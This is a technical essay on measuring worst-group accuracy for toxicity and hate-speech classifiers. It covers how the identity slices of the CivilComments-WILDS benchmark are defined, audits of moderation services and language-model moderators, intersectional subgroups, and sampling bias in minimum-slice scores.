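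On the ToxiGen dataset, Google flagged 39.1% of all harmless statements. But it flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them hateful and half harmless. Even if it caught all 200 hateful ones, it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones, or 92.5%. Accuracy without the split by label would make this look much milder, because it is between 46% and 54% on these 400 statements, compared with 62.7% on the whole dataset.

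The audit does not include a full table of error rates by group and label, so readers cannot calculate any service's worst-group accuracy. Its table by group shows how well each service ranks toxic texts above harmless ones, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. On Civil Comments, Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective all scored lowest on comments about LGBTQIA+ people (85%, 72% and 86%), followed by comments about Black people (86%, 73% and 87%). According to the paper's text, moderation across the datasets was second most accurate for Black people, but these figures show the opposite for Civil Comments.

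#### Swapping one group for another

Differences between groups could arise because comments about some groups are harder to judge. To rule this out, the team changed only the identity term in a sentence and compared the scores. They used 34 pairs of terms, such as "Muslim" and "Christian", in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain.

"Being Muslim is fun" had an average score of 0.42 across the services, compared with 0.36 for "Being Christian is fun", but "Being Asian is fun" scored only 0.21, compared with 0.33 for "Being White is fun". Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores in every service and dataset. The average rise for "gay" was 0.24, enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.30 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5. Terms for Latinx people often lowered the score, which helps explain why the services missed hate against them.

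Swapping identity terms within a sentence gives stronger evidence of a shortcut than error rates do, because the rest of the sentence stays the same. But the identity term does not explain every failure. Google's scores showed no large bias against Muslim terms, although its false positives had led the team to expect one. The team suggests that related words in the comments may have caused those false positives.

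The team also estimated how much each word contributed to the services' mistakes by masking words and observing how the scores changed. Identity terms such as "gay" and "jews" were among the words that contributed most to false positives, and positive words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed to misses. Two of the researchers then classified 928 false positives and 1,086 misses by hand. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives but only 6% of Perspective's. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of each service's misses. A service that relies on identity terms can thus flag harmless texts that contain them and miss hateful texts that do not.

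### Language models as moderators

One of the five services, Google's, ran on a fine-tuned version of PaLM 2, a large language model, and it flagged far more harmless comments than the others. Using a language model therefore does not remove the problem by itself, though this result is from 2024 and newer models may behave differently.

Whether a language model flags too much or too little depends partly on how its developers trained it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), describes a 2025 comparison by Zhang. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, two models trained to follow instructions, labeled too few texts as abusive. Zhang attributes this to training data with mostly negative labels. LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which were also tuned on human feedback, labeled too many, and Zhang attributes this to tuning for caution. The first pair is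 therefore likely to be least accurate on toxic slices, and the second pair on harmless ones. The survey gives no results by identity for this comparison, so it does not show which groups would fare worst.

In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) compare groups by inserting different ones into the same sentence. In one example, a model gives a hateful sentence a score of 0.88 when it is about Black people, 0.82 for immigrants and 0.69 for white people. At a threshold of 0.7, a site would remove the first two versions and leave the third up. On a collection of tweets from extremist groups, GPT-3.5's scores for versions of the same sentence had an average variance of 0.11 to 0.12, depending on the setup, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The group named could therefore easily decide the outcome.

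A second prompt, which told the model to judge the sentence without regard to the group, reduced the variance to about 0.0001 or less. But the prompt also told the model to keep the scores within 0.02 of each other, so the near-equal scores mainly show that it followed instructions. Low variance also doesn't imply accuracy, since a model that gave every sentence a score of 0.1 would have zero variance and miss all of the hate. Ren and colleagues report no accuracy and no slices by label, and they evaluated only hateful sentences, so the experiment could not detect false positives.

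In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and smaller models that they trained for the task. The models had to decide whether a text was biased and which of nine characteristics it targeted, such as race, religion or disability. The 46,781 texts came from 12 datasets. The smaller trained models did well overall, but detection remained uneven across the nine characteristics and weaker for texts that targeted several at once. Llama Guard 3, a model built to screen the inputs and outputs of AI systems, missed subtle bias.

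These results correspond to the toxic slices, but the labels do not divide harmless texts by group. Majumdar and colleagues put every text that attacks no one into a single "unbiased" category, whichever group it mentions. If a model wrongly flagged most harmless texts about Muslims, it would make more mistakes in that category, but the labels would not show that those texts were about Muslims.

*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, the comparison of 36 prompts discussed in the previous section, reports a language model's results for slices defined by both identity and label. The worst slice was often harmless comments that mention white people. Neither the detection rates of Majumdar's team nor the sentence swaps of Ren's team could have revealed this failure.

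## How the slices are defined

To define the 16 slices of CivilComments-WILDS, its designers chose how many votes make a comment count as toxic and how many make it count as mentioning an identity. They also merged some of the 24 identity labels, left out others, and let one comment belong to several slices. Changing any of these choices can change a classifier's worst-group accuracy even if its predictions stay the same.

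### How many votes make a label

The benchmark uses a majority vote for both toxicity and identity, but other studies' cutoffs for an identity mention range from a single rater to more than half. Mansouri requires at least half. The difference between "half" and "more than half" is larger than it looks because each comment had few raters. *Centering the Margins* (2023), an audit of three toxicity classifiers, reports between 4 and 10 per comment.

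Suppose half of all raters would see a reference to Muslims in a comment. With four raters, the comment has a 31% chance of entering the Muslim slice if more than half must see the reference, 69% if at least half must, and 94% if one is enough.

A looser rule mostly adds comments that refer to a group indirectly. A classifier that reacts to identity words may classify the harmless ones correctly, since many contain no such word. Accuracy on the harmless slice would then rise, even though the classifier's response to the word "Muslim" had not changed.

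Moving the toxicity cutoff changes which decision is correct for some comments. In an invented example, 1,300 comments mention Muslims, and a 50% cutoff labels 1,000 of them harmless and 300 toxic. Of the harmless comments, 100 were rated toxic by at least 30% but less than 50% of their raters, and the classifier flags 60 of those 100. Lowering the cutoff to 30% moves all 100 into the toxic slice, so the 60 flags become correct and the 40 decisions not to flag become errors.

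| Votes needed for "toxic" | Harmless comments passed | Accuracy | Toxic comments flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 840 of 1,000 | 84.0% | 225 of 300 | 75.0% |
| 30% | 800 of 900 | 88.9% | 285 of 400 | 71.3% |

The lower of the two accuracies falls by almost four points, even though the classifier flags the same comments as before. Neither cutoff is obviously right. With a cutoff of one half, a comment that four out of ten raters found toxic counts as harmless, so flagging it counts as a mistake. *Centering the Margins* uses this cutoff but warns that it may hide the opinions of raters in the minority.

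Comments without identity votes also need a rule. The benchmark leaves them out, but Surana sampled 200,000 comments from the full collection. Of the 20,000 in the test set, 18,217 (91%) count as mentioning no identity. Most of these probably received no identity votes, so some may well mention an identity.

### Merged identities

The benchmark merges ten of the identity labels into two so that the slices are large enough to measure. "Other religions" combines the labels for Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other religion. "LGBTQ" combines homosexual, bisexual, other sexual orientation, transgender and other gender. A comment counts for a merged identity if it has any of that identity's five labels. Each of the eight final identities has at least 500 toxic and 500 harmless test comments.

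A merged slice can hide a failure on one of its parts. Suppose a merged slice has 1,000 comments, of which 100 mention Hindus, and the classifier gets 55 of those 100 and 745 of the other 900 right. Its accuracy is then 55% on the comments about Hindus, 82.8% on the rest and 80% on the whole slice. If the lowest accuracy on any other slice is 70%, the worst-group accuracy is 70% with the merged slice, but 55% if the comments about Hindus form their own slice. Developers would also have little reason to fix the problem, because raising accuracy on those comments from 55% to 83% would raise the merged slice's accuracy by only 2.8 points and leave the worst-group accuracy at 70%.

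How bad the hidden failure can be depends on the size of the part. A part cannot contain more errors than the whole slice, so if the slice has accuracy a and the part makes up a share w of it:

accuracy on the part ≥ 1 − (1 − a) / w

If a classifier is 80% accurate on a slice, its accuracy on any half of the slice's comments must be at least 60%. Its accuracy could be as low as 20% on a quarter of the comments, and 0% on a fifth or less.

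If no comment mentions more than one of the merged identities, the merged slice's accuracy is a weighted average of its parts' accuracies, so merging can only raise worst-group accuracy or leave it unchanged. If some comments mention more than one, merging can in rare cases lower it. For example, if a classifier were right about comments that mention both Jews and atheists but wrong about those that mention only one of them, the merged slice could have lower accuracy than either part, because the shared comments would count once instead of twice.

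The identities inside "other religions" probably differ from one another. Borkan's team found that Perspective's remaining false positives were especially common on comments that mentioned Black, gay or Jewish people, while the word "atheist" barely predicted toxicity on Wikipedia's Talk pages. The benchmark puts comments about Jews and atheists in the same two slices. Surana keeps Jewish as a separate identity, with 83 test comments, but leaves out Hindus and atheists because each had fewer than 50.

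Merging identity groups can make more sense in training than in testing. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) used data about people to compare three sets of training labels. One set put Asian people and Pacific Islanders in a single group, another in two groups, and another in more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. The paper suggests that coarser labels may work better in some cases because a model can overfit small groups, learning accidents of the few examples it has, and because some groups are similar enough to benefit from being treated as one. Whichever labels they used in training, the researchers measured differences in true positive rates between the finest groups. A toxicity benchmark could likewise let developers train on merged identities and still report results for each separate identity.

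### Identities without a slice

The designers also left out the label for psychiatric or mental illness, which Jigsaw's competition had included, because too few comments had that label to estimate accuracy well. They noted that their own classifiers seemed to do better on this identity than on the others, so it was unlikely to have been the worst. That argument is reasonable for their classifiers, but a different classifier could do worst on comments about mental illness, and its worst-group accuracy would not show it.

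Seven more of the 24 labels have no slice: heterosexual, Asian, Latino, other race or ethnicity, and the three remaining disability labels. Hartmann and colleagues audited commercial services and found that they more often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latinx people. CivilComments-WILDS has no slice for any of these three groups, so a classifier with the same weakness could still score well on it. Heterosexuality also has no slice, although comments that mention it are toxic more often than comments that mention women, men or transgender people.

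Requiring a minimum number of comments has the same effect as dropping identities by hand. Mansouri requires at least 100 comments in a slice, and Surana requires at least 50 for an identity. Dropping a slice can never lower worst-group accuracy, so a stricter minimum tends to make a classifier look better. Researchers use these rules because small slices give unreliable accuracy estimates.

### Comments that mention several identities

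CivilComments-WILDS counts a comment in the slice of every identity it mentions. Other researchers assign a comment that mentions several identities to only one of them, or exclude it. For example, a hypothetical classifier correctly labels 85% of 900 harmless comments that mention only Muslims, 80% of 300 that mention only LGBTQ people, and 50% of 100 that mention both. Its accuracy on harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people is 72.5% if the comments that mention both groups are included, and 80% if they are excluded.

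| Rule for comments that mention both | Muslim slice | LGBTQ slice | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count in both slices | 81.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Assign to Muslim | 81.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Assign to LGBTQ | 85.0% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Exclude | 85.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The classifier misclassifies half of the comments that mention both groups. Excluding them hides these errors. Assigning all of these comments to the larger slice dilutes the errors, and here it gives the same worst-group accuracy as excluding them.

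Surana's rule counts only the first identity for each comment. If "first" means first in a list of labels rather than first in the text, the order of the list affects the result. However, the rule may apply only to the groups used in training. The eight identity groups in the published results add up to 2,427 test comments, but only 1,783 test comments mention any identity, so some comments must count more than once.

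*Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021), a version of the underreporting paper described earlier, gives the exclusion rule in full. The rule excludes a comment only if it mentions more than one identity of the same kind, so a comment that mentions Black women stays in the comparisons by gender and by race. The groups within each comparison therefore don't overlap.

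Another approach is to define slices by the groups a comment is aimed at. In *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) built a system that detects the groups a post is "directed at or about", allows several per post, and tries to be equally accurate for every group. Slices based on targets would fit the harm of missed abuse better than slices based on mentions. But "directed at or about" covers both, so praise for Muslims and an attack on them could still end up under the same group.

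### Combinations of identities

A comment about Black women counts in the slices for Black people and for women, but the benchmark has no slice for the combination. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of what this can hide. In a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, a classifier gives a positive result to every Black man and every white woman and to nobody else. Half of each race and half of each gender get a positive result, so comparing results by race or by gender alone would not reveal the disparity between the combinations. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern fairness gerrymandering.

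A milder version could occur in a toxicity classifier. The table gives invented accuracies for harmless comments, with 1,000 comments for each combination.

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 65% | 95% | 80% |
| White | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Black and white together | 80% | 80% | 80% |

All four single-identity slices have an accuracy of 80%, but with a slice for each combination, the lowest accuracy would be 65%.

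Worst-group accuracy gives some protection here that comparing groups does not. If the classifier in the original example flagged comments and all the comments were harmless, every single-identity slice would have an accuracy of 50%. The rates would be equal, but a worst-group accuracy of 50% would still look bad. High accuracy on the single-identity slices also limits how badly the classifier can do on a combination of identities, by the same inequality as for merged slices, but the limit is weak because most combinations make up only a small part of the slices they belong to.

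#### How many combinations to check

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), a paper on training models without knowing the groups in advance, tested classifiers on every pair of identities in the benchmark. The eight identities form 28 pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless slice, which adds 56 slices to the original 16 for a total of 72. A classifier's worst-group accuracy over all 72 can't be higher than over the original 16, so it would be unfair to compare one method's score over 72 slices with another's over 16.

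Slicing by combinations of more attributes quickly becomes difficult, because d yes-or-no attributes have 2^d possible combinations. Eight identities give 256, and all 24 labels give almost 17 million. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a subgroup that a classifier treats unfairly is, in general, as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient solution, though ordinary learning algorithms often find such subgroups in practice. In their tests on a dataset about crime in American communities with 18 protected attributes, standard training methods produced classifiers that treated some subgroups unfairly. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites later experiments in which common methods for making models fairer often met the fairness conditions for single attributes but failed on combinations.

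A computer can check all 256 combinations of the benchmark's eight identities almost instantly. The obstacle is that many combinations have very few toxic comments, and the designers warned that accuracy on such combinations is hard to estimate.

Kearns and colleagues deal with rare groups by taking size into account. Their measure for equal rates of positive results is:

violation = share of the population in the group × |rate in the group − overall rate|

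When a measure weights gaps by group size, a 50-point gap for a group that makes up 1% of the population counts the same as a one-point gap for a group that makes up half. This weighting makes the measure easier to estimate but gives small groups little protection. Worst-group accuracy does not weight groups by size.

A fairness measure cannot cover every possible subgroup, because any classifier that makes mistakes has an accuracy of zero on the group of comments it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore restrict the subgroups to those that a fairly simple rule can define from protected attributes. This also makes the results easier to act on, since a subgroup such as "comments that mention Black women" describes a group of people. Kearns and colleagues cite an investigation reporting that Facebook's hate speech policy in 2017 protected combinations such as Black women as groups of their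 own.

### Test protocols in robustness research

Researchers often test methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts on several datasets, including Civil Comments. Most of the others, such as the bird photographs, have groups that don't overlap, so researchers tend to simplify the Civil Comments groups to match. Some of these changes affect only training, while others change what the score measures.

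#### Four groups in training, 16 in testing

To try methods that need separate groups, the benchmark's designers divided the training comments into four: toxic or harmless, with or without a mention of Black people. They chose this identity because one of their earlier classifiers had its lowest accuracy on harmless comments mentioning Black people. They still tested on all 16 slices. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.0% with these four groups, compared with 69.1% when it balanced only toxic and harmless comments. Accuracy improved slightly for comments mentioning Black people but fell for some others, such as harmless comments mentioning LGBTQ people. Dividing the training data into 512 groups, one for every combination of the eight identities and the label, gave similar results.

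Kim, Lim and Song (2022), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, use the same four training groups, because training on every combination would be inefficient. They use worst-group accuracy over all 16 slices both to choose their settings and to report test results. Their method, a variant of group DRO, scores 71.4%. In terms of slices, this is comparable with the earlier 70.0%, because the test is the same and the choice of training groups is part of a method.

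The comparison has other weaknesses. Kim and colleagues took most of the competing scores in their results table from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. They averaged their own results over three training runs, whereas the benchmark's designers used five. The 70.0% score had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across runs, so a lead of 1.4 points is weak evidence that the new method is better.

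#### A single flag for any identity

Another simplification replaces the eight identities with one flag for comments that mention any of them. The benchmark's data include such a flag, covering all the original identity labels. Mansouri uses one too, and it probably accounts for the two groups that paper adds to the usual 16. Replacing the other slices with this flag hides most of the differences between groups, though adding it to them does no harm.

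Pooling the eight identities would raise the worst-group accuracy of DistilBERT with group DRO from 69% to about 75% with no change to the classifier, unless it did worse on comments without an identity. This is a rough estimate from the published accuracies, which average about 86% on harmless comments and 75% on toxic ones when weighted by slice size, because comments with several identities count more than once. Pooling would also hide the difference in accuracy between harmless comments about Christians (92.6%) and about Black people (72.2%).

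#### An artificial correlation of 95%

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, rebuilt the training data so that an identity mention almost always meant a toxic comment:

| | Mentions an identity | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 15,000 | 800 |
| Harmless | 800 | 15,000 |

A classifier that flagged every comment with an identity mention and no others would be right on 95% of the rebuilt data, where a mention multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by almost 19. The connection is much weaker in the original archive, where a mention of homosexuality multiplies those odds by about 4.6.

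The rebuilt data suit the paper's purpose of testing active learning, where an algorithm chooses which comments people should label next. A strong shortcut makes it easy to see whether the chosen comments help a model unlearn it. In a test that started with 4,500 labeled comments and added 500 more, the new method raised accuracy from 39.1% to 63.1% with one way of choosing comments.

These percentages, however, measure accuracy on comments that go against the correlation, meaning harmless comments that mention an identity and toxic comments that don't. They are not worst-group accuracies, because they pool the comments instead of taking the minimum across slices. They also leave out toxic comments that mention an identity, which make up eight of the benchmark's 16 slices, and include toxic comments without one, which the benchmark puts in no slice. If half the scored comments were harmless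 and half toxic, a classifier that never flagged anything would score 50%, more than the 39.1%, even though its worst-group accuracy on the benchmark would be zero.

#### Scores side by side

| Source | Test score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, standard training | Lowest of 16 slices | 56.0% |
| Kim and colleagues, new method | Lowest of 16 slices | 71.4% |
| Mansouri, logistic regression | Lowest of 18 slices | 44.0% |
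| Chew and Wang, usual active learning | Accuracy on comments that go against the correlation | 39.1% |
| Chew and Wang, new method | Accuracy on comments that go against the correlation | 63.1% |

Scores are comparable only if they use the same test comments, vote cutoffs, slices and rule for overlaps. Ranking these results would place Chew and Wang's method above the benchmark's standard training and below Kim's method, but the ranking would mean nothing, because a classifier could move up or down it just by switching protocols. Papers that call their dataset "CivilComments" and their measure "worst-group" or "minority-group" accuracy don't always meet these conditions, so comparing their scores requires checking the appendix.

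### Groups found by outlier detection

Fixed slices only reveal problems with groups that someone thought to list. *Centering the Margins* looks for affected groups by finding outliers, based on the idea from disability studies that people further from a society's norm face more harm. The researchers represented each of 20,589 comments from the Civil Comments data by its identity labels. They then used Local Outlier Factor, an algorithm that compares how closely packed the data are around a point and around its neighbors, to mark the most isolated 5% of comments, about 1,000, as outliers. These comments mention an unusual identity or an unusual combination of identities.

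Outlier comments mentioned 3.7 identities on average, compared with 1.53 for the rest, so the method finds combinations that single-identity slices would miss. Perspective also did worse on outliers. Its mean squared error, the average squared difference between its score and the raters' value, was 35.6% higher on outliers for toxicity and 70.4% higher for identity attacks.

Error on the identity outliers was 14.0% higher for a version of ELECTRA, a small language model, but 2.1% lower for a version of RoBERTa. RoBERTa did 35.2% worse on comments with unusual wording, which the team identified by applying the same algorithm to the text. The identity outliers were also 40.2% more toxic on average, so part of the extra error may come from the larger share of toxic comments rather than from rare identities. Separate results for toxic and harmless comments would help settle this, but mean squared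 error combines false positives and misses.

Auditors benefit from not having to choose the combinations in advance, but the "outliers" don't correspond to a particular group of people. A Hindu organization can't tell from a classifier's worse performance on unusual comments whether its members are affected, or whether the classifier deletes their posts or leaves up abuse against them. The researchers could partly answer the first question by checking which comments were in the outlier group. It included more than half of the comments for six of the 24 identity labels, among them Hinduism, bisexuality and physical disability, each of which CivilComments-WILDS merges or omits.

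Which comments count as outliers also depends on the dataset. A comment about Hindus is unusual on American news sites but would be ordinary on an Indian one, so the same audit could cover different people on the two sites. Defining outliers by identity still requires detailed identity labels, which most datasets lack. Using text instead avoids the need for these labels, but it finds unusual language, which is even harder to connect to a group.

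### The worst subpopulation above a minimum size

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) replaces the list of groups with a minimum group size. The auditor chooses which attributes may define a group, such as identity mentions, label and comment length, and sets the smallest share α of the data that a group may make up. The measure is the model's highest average loss on any such group. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct decision, this is the highest error rate among those groups.

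To calculate it, the auditor estimates the error rate for each combination of attributes, sorts the comments from the highest estimated rate to the lowest, and averages over the first α of them. An invented test set with four kinds of comments shows how this works:

| Kind of comment | Share of test set | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% |
| B | 3% | 30% |
| C | 15% | 15% |
| D | 80% | 5% |

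When α is 2%, the worst subpopulation is A, with an accuracy of 60%. At 5%, it consists of A and B, with an accuracy of (2 × 60 + 3 × 70) / 5 = 66%. At 10%, it also includes a third of C, and the accuracy rises to 75.5%. At 100%, it is the whole test set, so its accuracy is the average, 92%.

An auditor can also start with a required accuracy and find the smallest α that meets it. For a required accuracy of 75%, that α is 9.5%. Li and colleagues call this value a certificate of robustness, meaning that accuracy is at least 75% on every subpopulation that the chosen attributes can define and that makes up at least 9.5% of the data, including combinations of attributes that nobody listed. In data on doses of a blood thinner, for instance, they found that a model's error varied much more when they considered age and race together than separately.

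The guarantee depends on the choice of attributes. If the attributes leave out the toxicity label, each subpopulation mixes toxic and harmless comments, and opposite errors can cancel out as they do in a slice not split by label. If they include the full text and the label, the worst subpopulation contains only comments the classifier got wrong. A classifier with an average accuracy of 92.2% would have zero accuracy on that subpopulation at any α up to 7.8%.

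The minimum subpopulation size, α, matters just as much. Li and colleagues give 20% as an example. For the blood thinner data they use 5%, which is the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or older. In CivilComments-WILDS, the largest toxic slice makes up 1.7% of the test set, so a guarantee for subpopulations of at least 5% would cover none of the toxic slices. To cover all 16 slices, toxic and non-toxic, α would have to be 0.39% or less, because toxic comments that mention other religions make up 0.39% of the test set.

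In practice, the auditor doesn't know the true error rate for each combination of attributes and has to train a second model to predict it. Li and colleagues train this model on one part of the data and calculate the estimate on another, correcting for the model's errors. The estimate can still be too optimistic if the second model doesn't predict high error rates where the classifier does badly.

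The worst subpopulation may also have no useful name. At 5%, the example combines A and B, which could be toxic comments about Hindus and harmless comments about Black women. The two groups share only a high error rate, and a site would need to catch more of the first and flag fewer of the second. An auditor who has to tell people that they are affected can use the method to find the worst subpopulation, see which identities are common in it, and then measure accuracy on each as an ordinary slice. The last step needs new test comments, because a group chosen for its high error rate will tend to look worse on the comments used to choose it. Mansouri takes this precaution when searching for unknown groups in the bird photographs, fixing each group's definition before evaluating it on images not used in the search.

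## Small slices and the statistical error of a minimum

Even when the slices are fixed, each slice's accuracy is an estimate from a sample of comments, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different value. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of 16 such estimates, and the lowest is often too low by chance.

### The error in one slice

Suppose p is a classifier's true accuracy on some kind of comment, meaning the share it would get right over an unlimited supply of them. If a slice contains n independent comments of that kind, the measured accuracy varies from sample to sample with a standard error of

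√(p(1 − p) / n)

In about 95% of samples, the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. The benchmark's smallest slice is the 520 toxic comments that mention other religions. DistilBERT's accuracy on this slice after standard training is 57.4%, with a standard error of √(0.574 × 0.426 / 520), or 2.2 percentage points, so the margin is about ±4.3 points. For the 3,335 harmless comments that mention Black people, where group DRO reached 72.2%, the margin is about ±1.5 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of comments, so halving it takes four times as many.

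The formula assumes that the comments are independent, which is doubtful here. The benchmark's designers assigned whole articles to the training, validation or test set, so a slice may contain many comments on the same news story. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) show in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* how much such clustering can matter. They analyzed speech recognition errors on 4,282 recorded snippets from only 105 speakers. Treating the snippets as independent gave strong evidence (p below 0.001) of an effect specific to combinations of race and gender, but when they averaged each speaker's snippets first, the intervals grew much wider and that evidence disappeared. The margins for toxicity slices are therefore best treated as minimums.

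The formula is also unreliable for very small slices. If a classifier gets 20 out of 20 comments right, the estimated standard error is zero, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 84% to 100%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a paper on clinical models, tested the simpler kind of interval in simulations. These intervals approached their intended 95% reliability at about 100 cases per subgroup and fell short of it in smaller subgroups. All 16 slices of the benchmark contain well over 100 comments, but many combinations of identities do not.

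### Why the minimum comes out too low

Suppose two slices both have a true accuracy of 75%, and the measured accuracy of each is independently 73% or 77% with equal probability. The lower measurement is 77% only if both are 77%, which happens one time in four; otherwise it is 73%. The minimum therefore averages 74%, although each slice averages 75%.

With more slices, the chance that at least one comes out low increases. If k independent slices of equal size have the same true accuracy p, then approximately:

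expected minimum = p − c × standard error

The constant c is 1.03 for 4 slices, 1.77 for 16 and 2.39 for 72, which is the number of slices if we include pairs of identities. The table shows the expected worst-group accuracy of a classifier whose true accuracy is 75% in every slice.

| Slices | Comments in each | Expected worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 75.0% |
| 4 | 520 | 73.0% |
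| 16 | 520 | 71.6% |
| 72 | 520 | 70.5% |
| 16 | 176 | 69.2% |
| 16 | 5,200 | 73.9% |

The row with 176 comments matters because the benchmark's validation set is about a third the size of its test set, so the smallest validation slice has roughly 176 comments.

The bias is larger when the slices' true accuracies are close together. If one slice is far below the rest, it comes out lowest in almost every sample, and the minimum is nearly unbiased. This difference in bias can put two classifiers in the wrong order. With 520 comments per slice, a classifier with a true accuracy of 75% in all 16 slices would score 71.6% on average, while one with 72% in a single slice and 90% in the other 15 would score about 72.0%. The first would have a slightly lower expected score even though it treats the groups equally and its true worst-slice accuracy is three points higher.

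Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, encountered this bias with image classifiers that return a set of possible labels, meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. With a separate threshold for each of four groups, the sets contained the right label 90.2% of the time on average across groups, but only 87.3% of the time in the worst group. To find out whether the method was failing that group, they simulated a procedure that was exactly valid for every group, using the same group sizes. Its worst group came out at 87.0% on one dataset, compared with 86.6% in the real results, and at 88.5% on the other, compared with 88.0%. Most of the shortfall thus came from sampling noise and from reporting a minimum. Before the experiments, they had set a criterion that every method should come within two points of the target in its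 worst group, which held in only one of eight settings. On one of the two datasets, an exactly valid procedure would also have missed that criterion on average.

#### What overlap changes

The table assumes independent slices, but in the benchmark a mistake on a comment that mentions several identities lowers several accuracies at once. If the classifier is about as accurate on the shared comments as on the rest, the correlation between the errors of two slices is:

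correlation = shared comments / √(size of first slice × size of second slice)

The minimum is less biased downward when the slices' errors are correlated, because there are fewer independent chances of an unusually low value. Suppose eight toxic slices of 520 comments all have a true accuracy of 75%. The expected minimum of their measured accuracies is 72.3% if they share no comments and 72.7% if every pair shares 156, which gives a correlation of 0.3. If all eight consisted of the same comments, there would be no bias. A toxic slice and a harmless one never share comments, so overlap creates no correlation between them.

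#### The wrong slice can come out worst

Sampling error affects which slice has the lowest accuracy as well as how low it is. Suppose the group DRO results were the true accuracies, with 69.2% for toxic comments that mention Christians and 72.0% to 72.2% for the next three slices. In a new test set of the same size, there would be about a 12% chance that accuracy on toxic comments about other religions fell below accuracy on those about Christians, and about a 15% chance that at least one of the three slices did (treating the slices as independent). A developer can learn almost nothing from the order of the three, because their margins of error are between 1.5 and 3.9 points and their accuracies differ by at most 0.2 points.

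Small slices are especially likely to have the highest or lowest measured accuracy. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability*, the subgroup with the largest estimated effect had a very uncertain estimate. A developer who always works on the slice with the lowest score may spend much of their effort on small slices that scored low by chance.

Most of the spread in accuracy across the eight toxic slices under group DRO, from 69.2% to 79.6%, is real, although the exact ranking is not reliable. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, correct for sampling error by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured accuracies. Here the variance is 12.3 and the average squared standard error is 1.5, in squared percentage points, so sampling explains about 12% of the variance. Variation between training runs explains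 roughly another 10%.

### Validation scores and test scores

CivilComments-WILDS allows a rough test of the bias. Its validation set, with 45,180 comments, is smaller than its test set but is divided among the slices in similar proportions. If small slices lower the minimum, worst-group accuracy should tend to be lower on the validation set.

The designers published both scores for seven training methods. Worst-group accuracy was 0.4 to 5.5 points lower on the validation set for six of them and 0.4 points higher for the seventh. Across all seven, the validation score was 2.3 points lower on average. Average accuracy was 0.1 to 0.3 points higher on the validation comments for every method, so those comments were not harder overall. Developers also usually choose settings that do well on validation data, which should raise the validation score.

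This pattern is consistent with the bias but does not prove it. All seven methods used the same two sets of comments, so they are not independent tests. If the validation set happened to contain unusually difficult toxic comments about one group, every method would do worse on it. For a slice with an accuracy of 57.4%, the gap between the two sets has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so even the largest observed gap could be due to chance. The average gap is close to the 2.4 points in the table above, but that match is partly luck, because the table assumes equal slices with equal accuracies. The sets also differ slightly in origin, since a third of the test articles came from the original dataset's test set, while all the validation articles came from its training set.

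A more direct test would hold the classifier and the pool of comments fixed. Researchers could draw many random thirds of the test set, compute worst-group accuracy on each, and compare the average with the score on the full set. They would need only the classifier's existing predictions.

### Random seeds do not measure sampling error

Published scores often come with a second number in brackets, such as 56.0 (3.6) for standard training on CivilComments-WILDS. The 3.6 is the standard deviation across five training runs with different random seeds, not a margin of error. The seed affects details such as the order of the training comments, so each run produces a slightly different classifier.

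All five classifiers are evaluated on the same comments. If the test set contains too many difficult comments about Jews, all five will score too low on toxic comments about "other religions", and their agreement can't reveal this error. More training runs would reduce the uncertainty about the method's average performance but leave the error from sampling the test comments almost unchanged.

For toxic comments that mention Christians, the standard deviation across the five group DRO runs was 2.0 points. The standard error of their average is 2.0 / √5, or 0.9 points. Sampling error adds up to 1.3 points, for a total of √(0.9² + 1.3²), or about 1.6. Considering only the variation between seeds would underestimate the uncertainty by almost half.

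In the image experiments, Octadion and colleagues found that worst-group results varied 5 to 17 times as much when they divided the images differently as when they changed the training seed. These ratios would probably be smaller for a toxicity classifier, because the team retrained only the last layer of each network in this experiment, which limits the effect of the seed. For two of the training methods, the result did not depend on the seed, so the standard deviation across seeds was zero even though the results still had sampling error.

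The team's intervals account for variation from both training and the choice of images. The team draws training seeds at random with replacement, then draws from the data splits within each seed, and repeats this 2,000 times. For a toxicity classifier, the second step would draw test comments or, better, whole articles.

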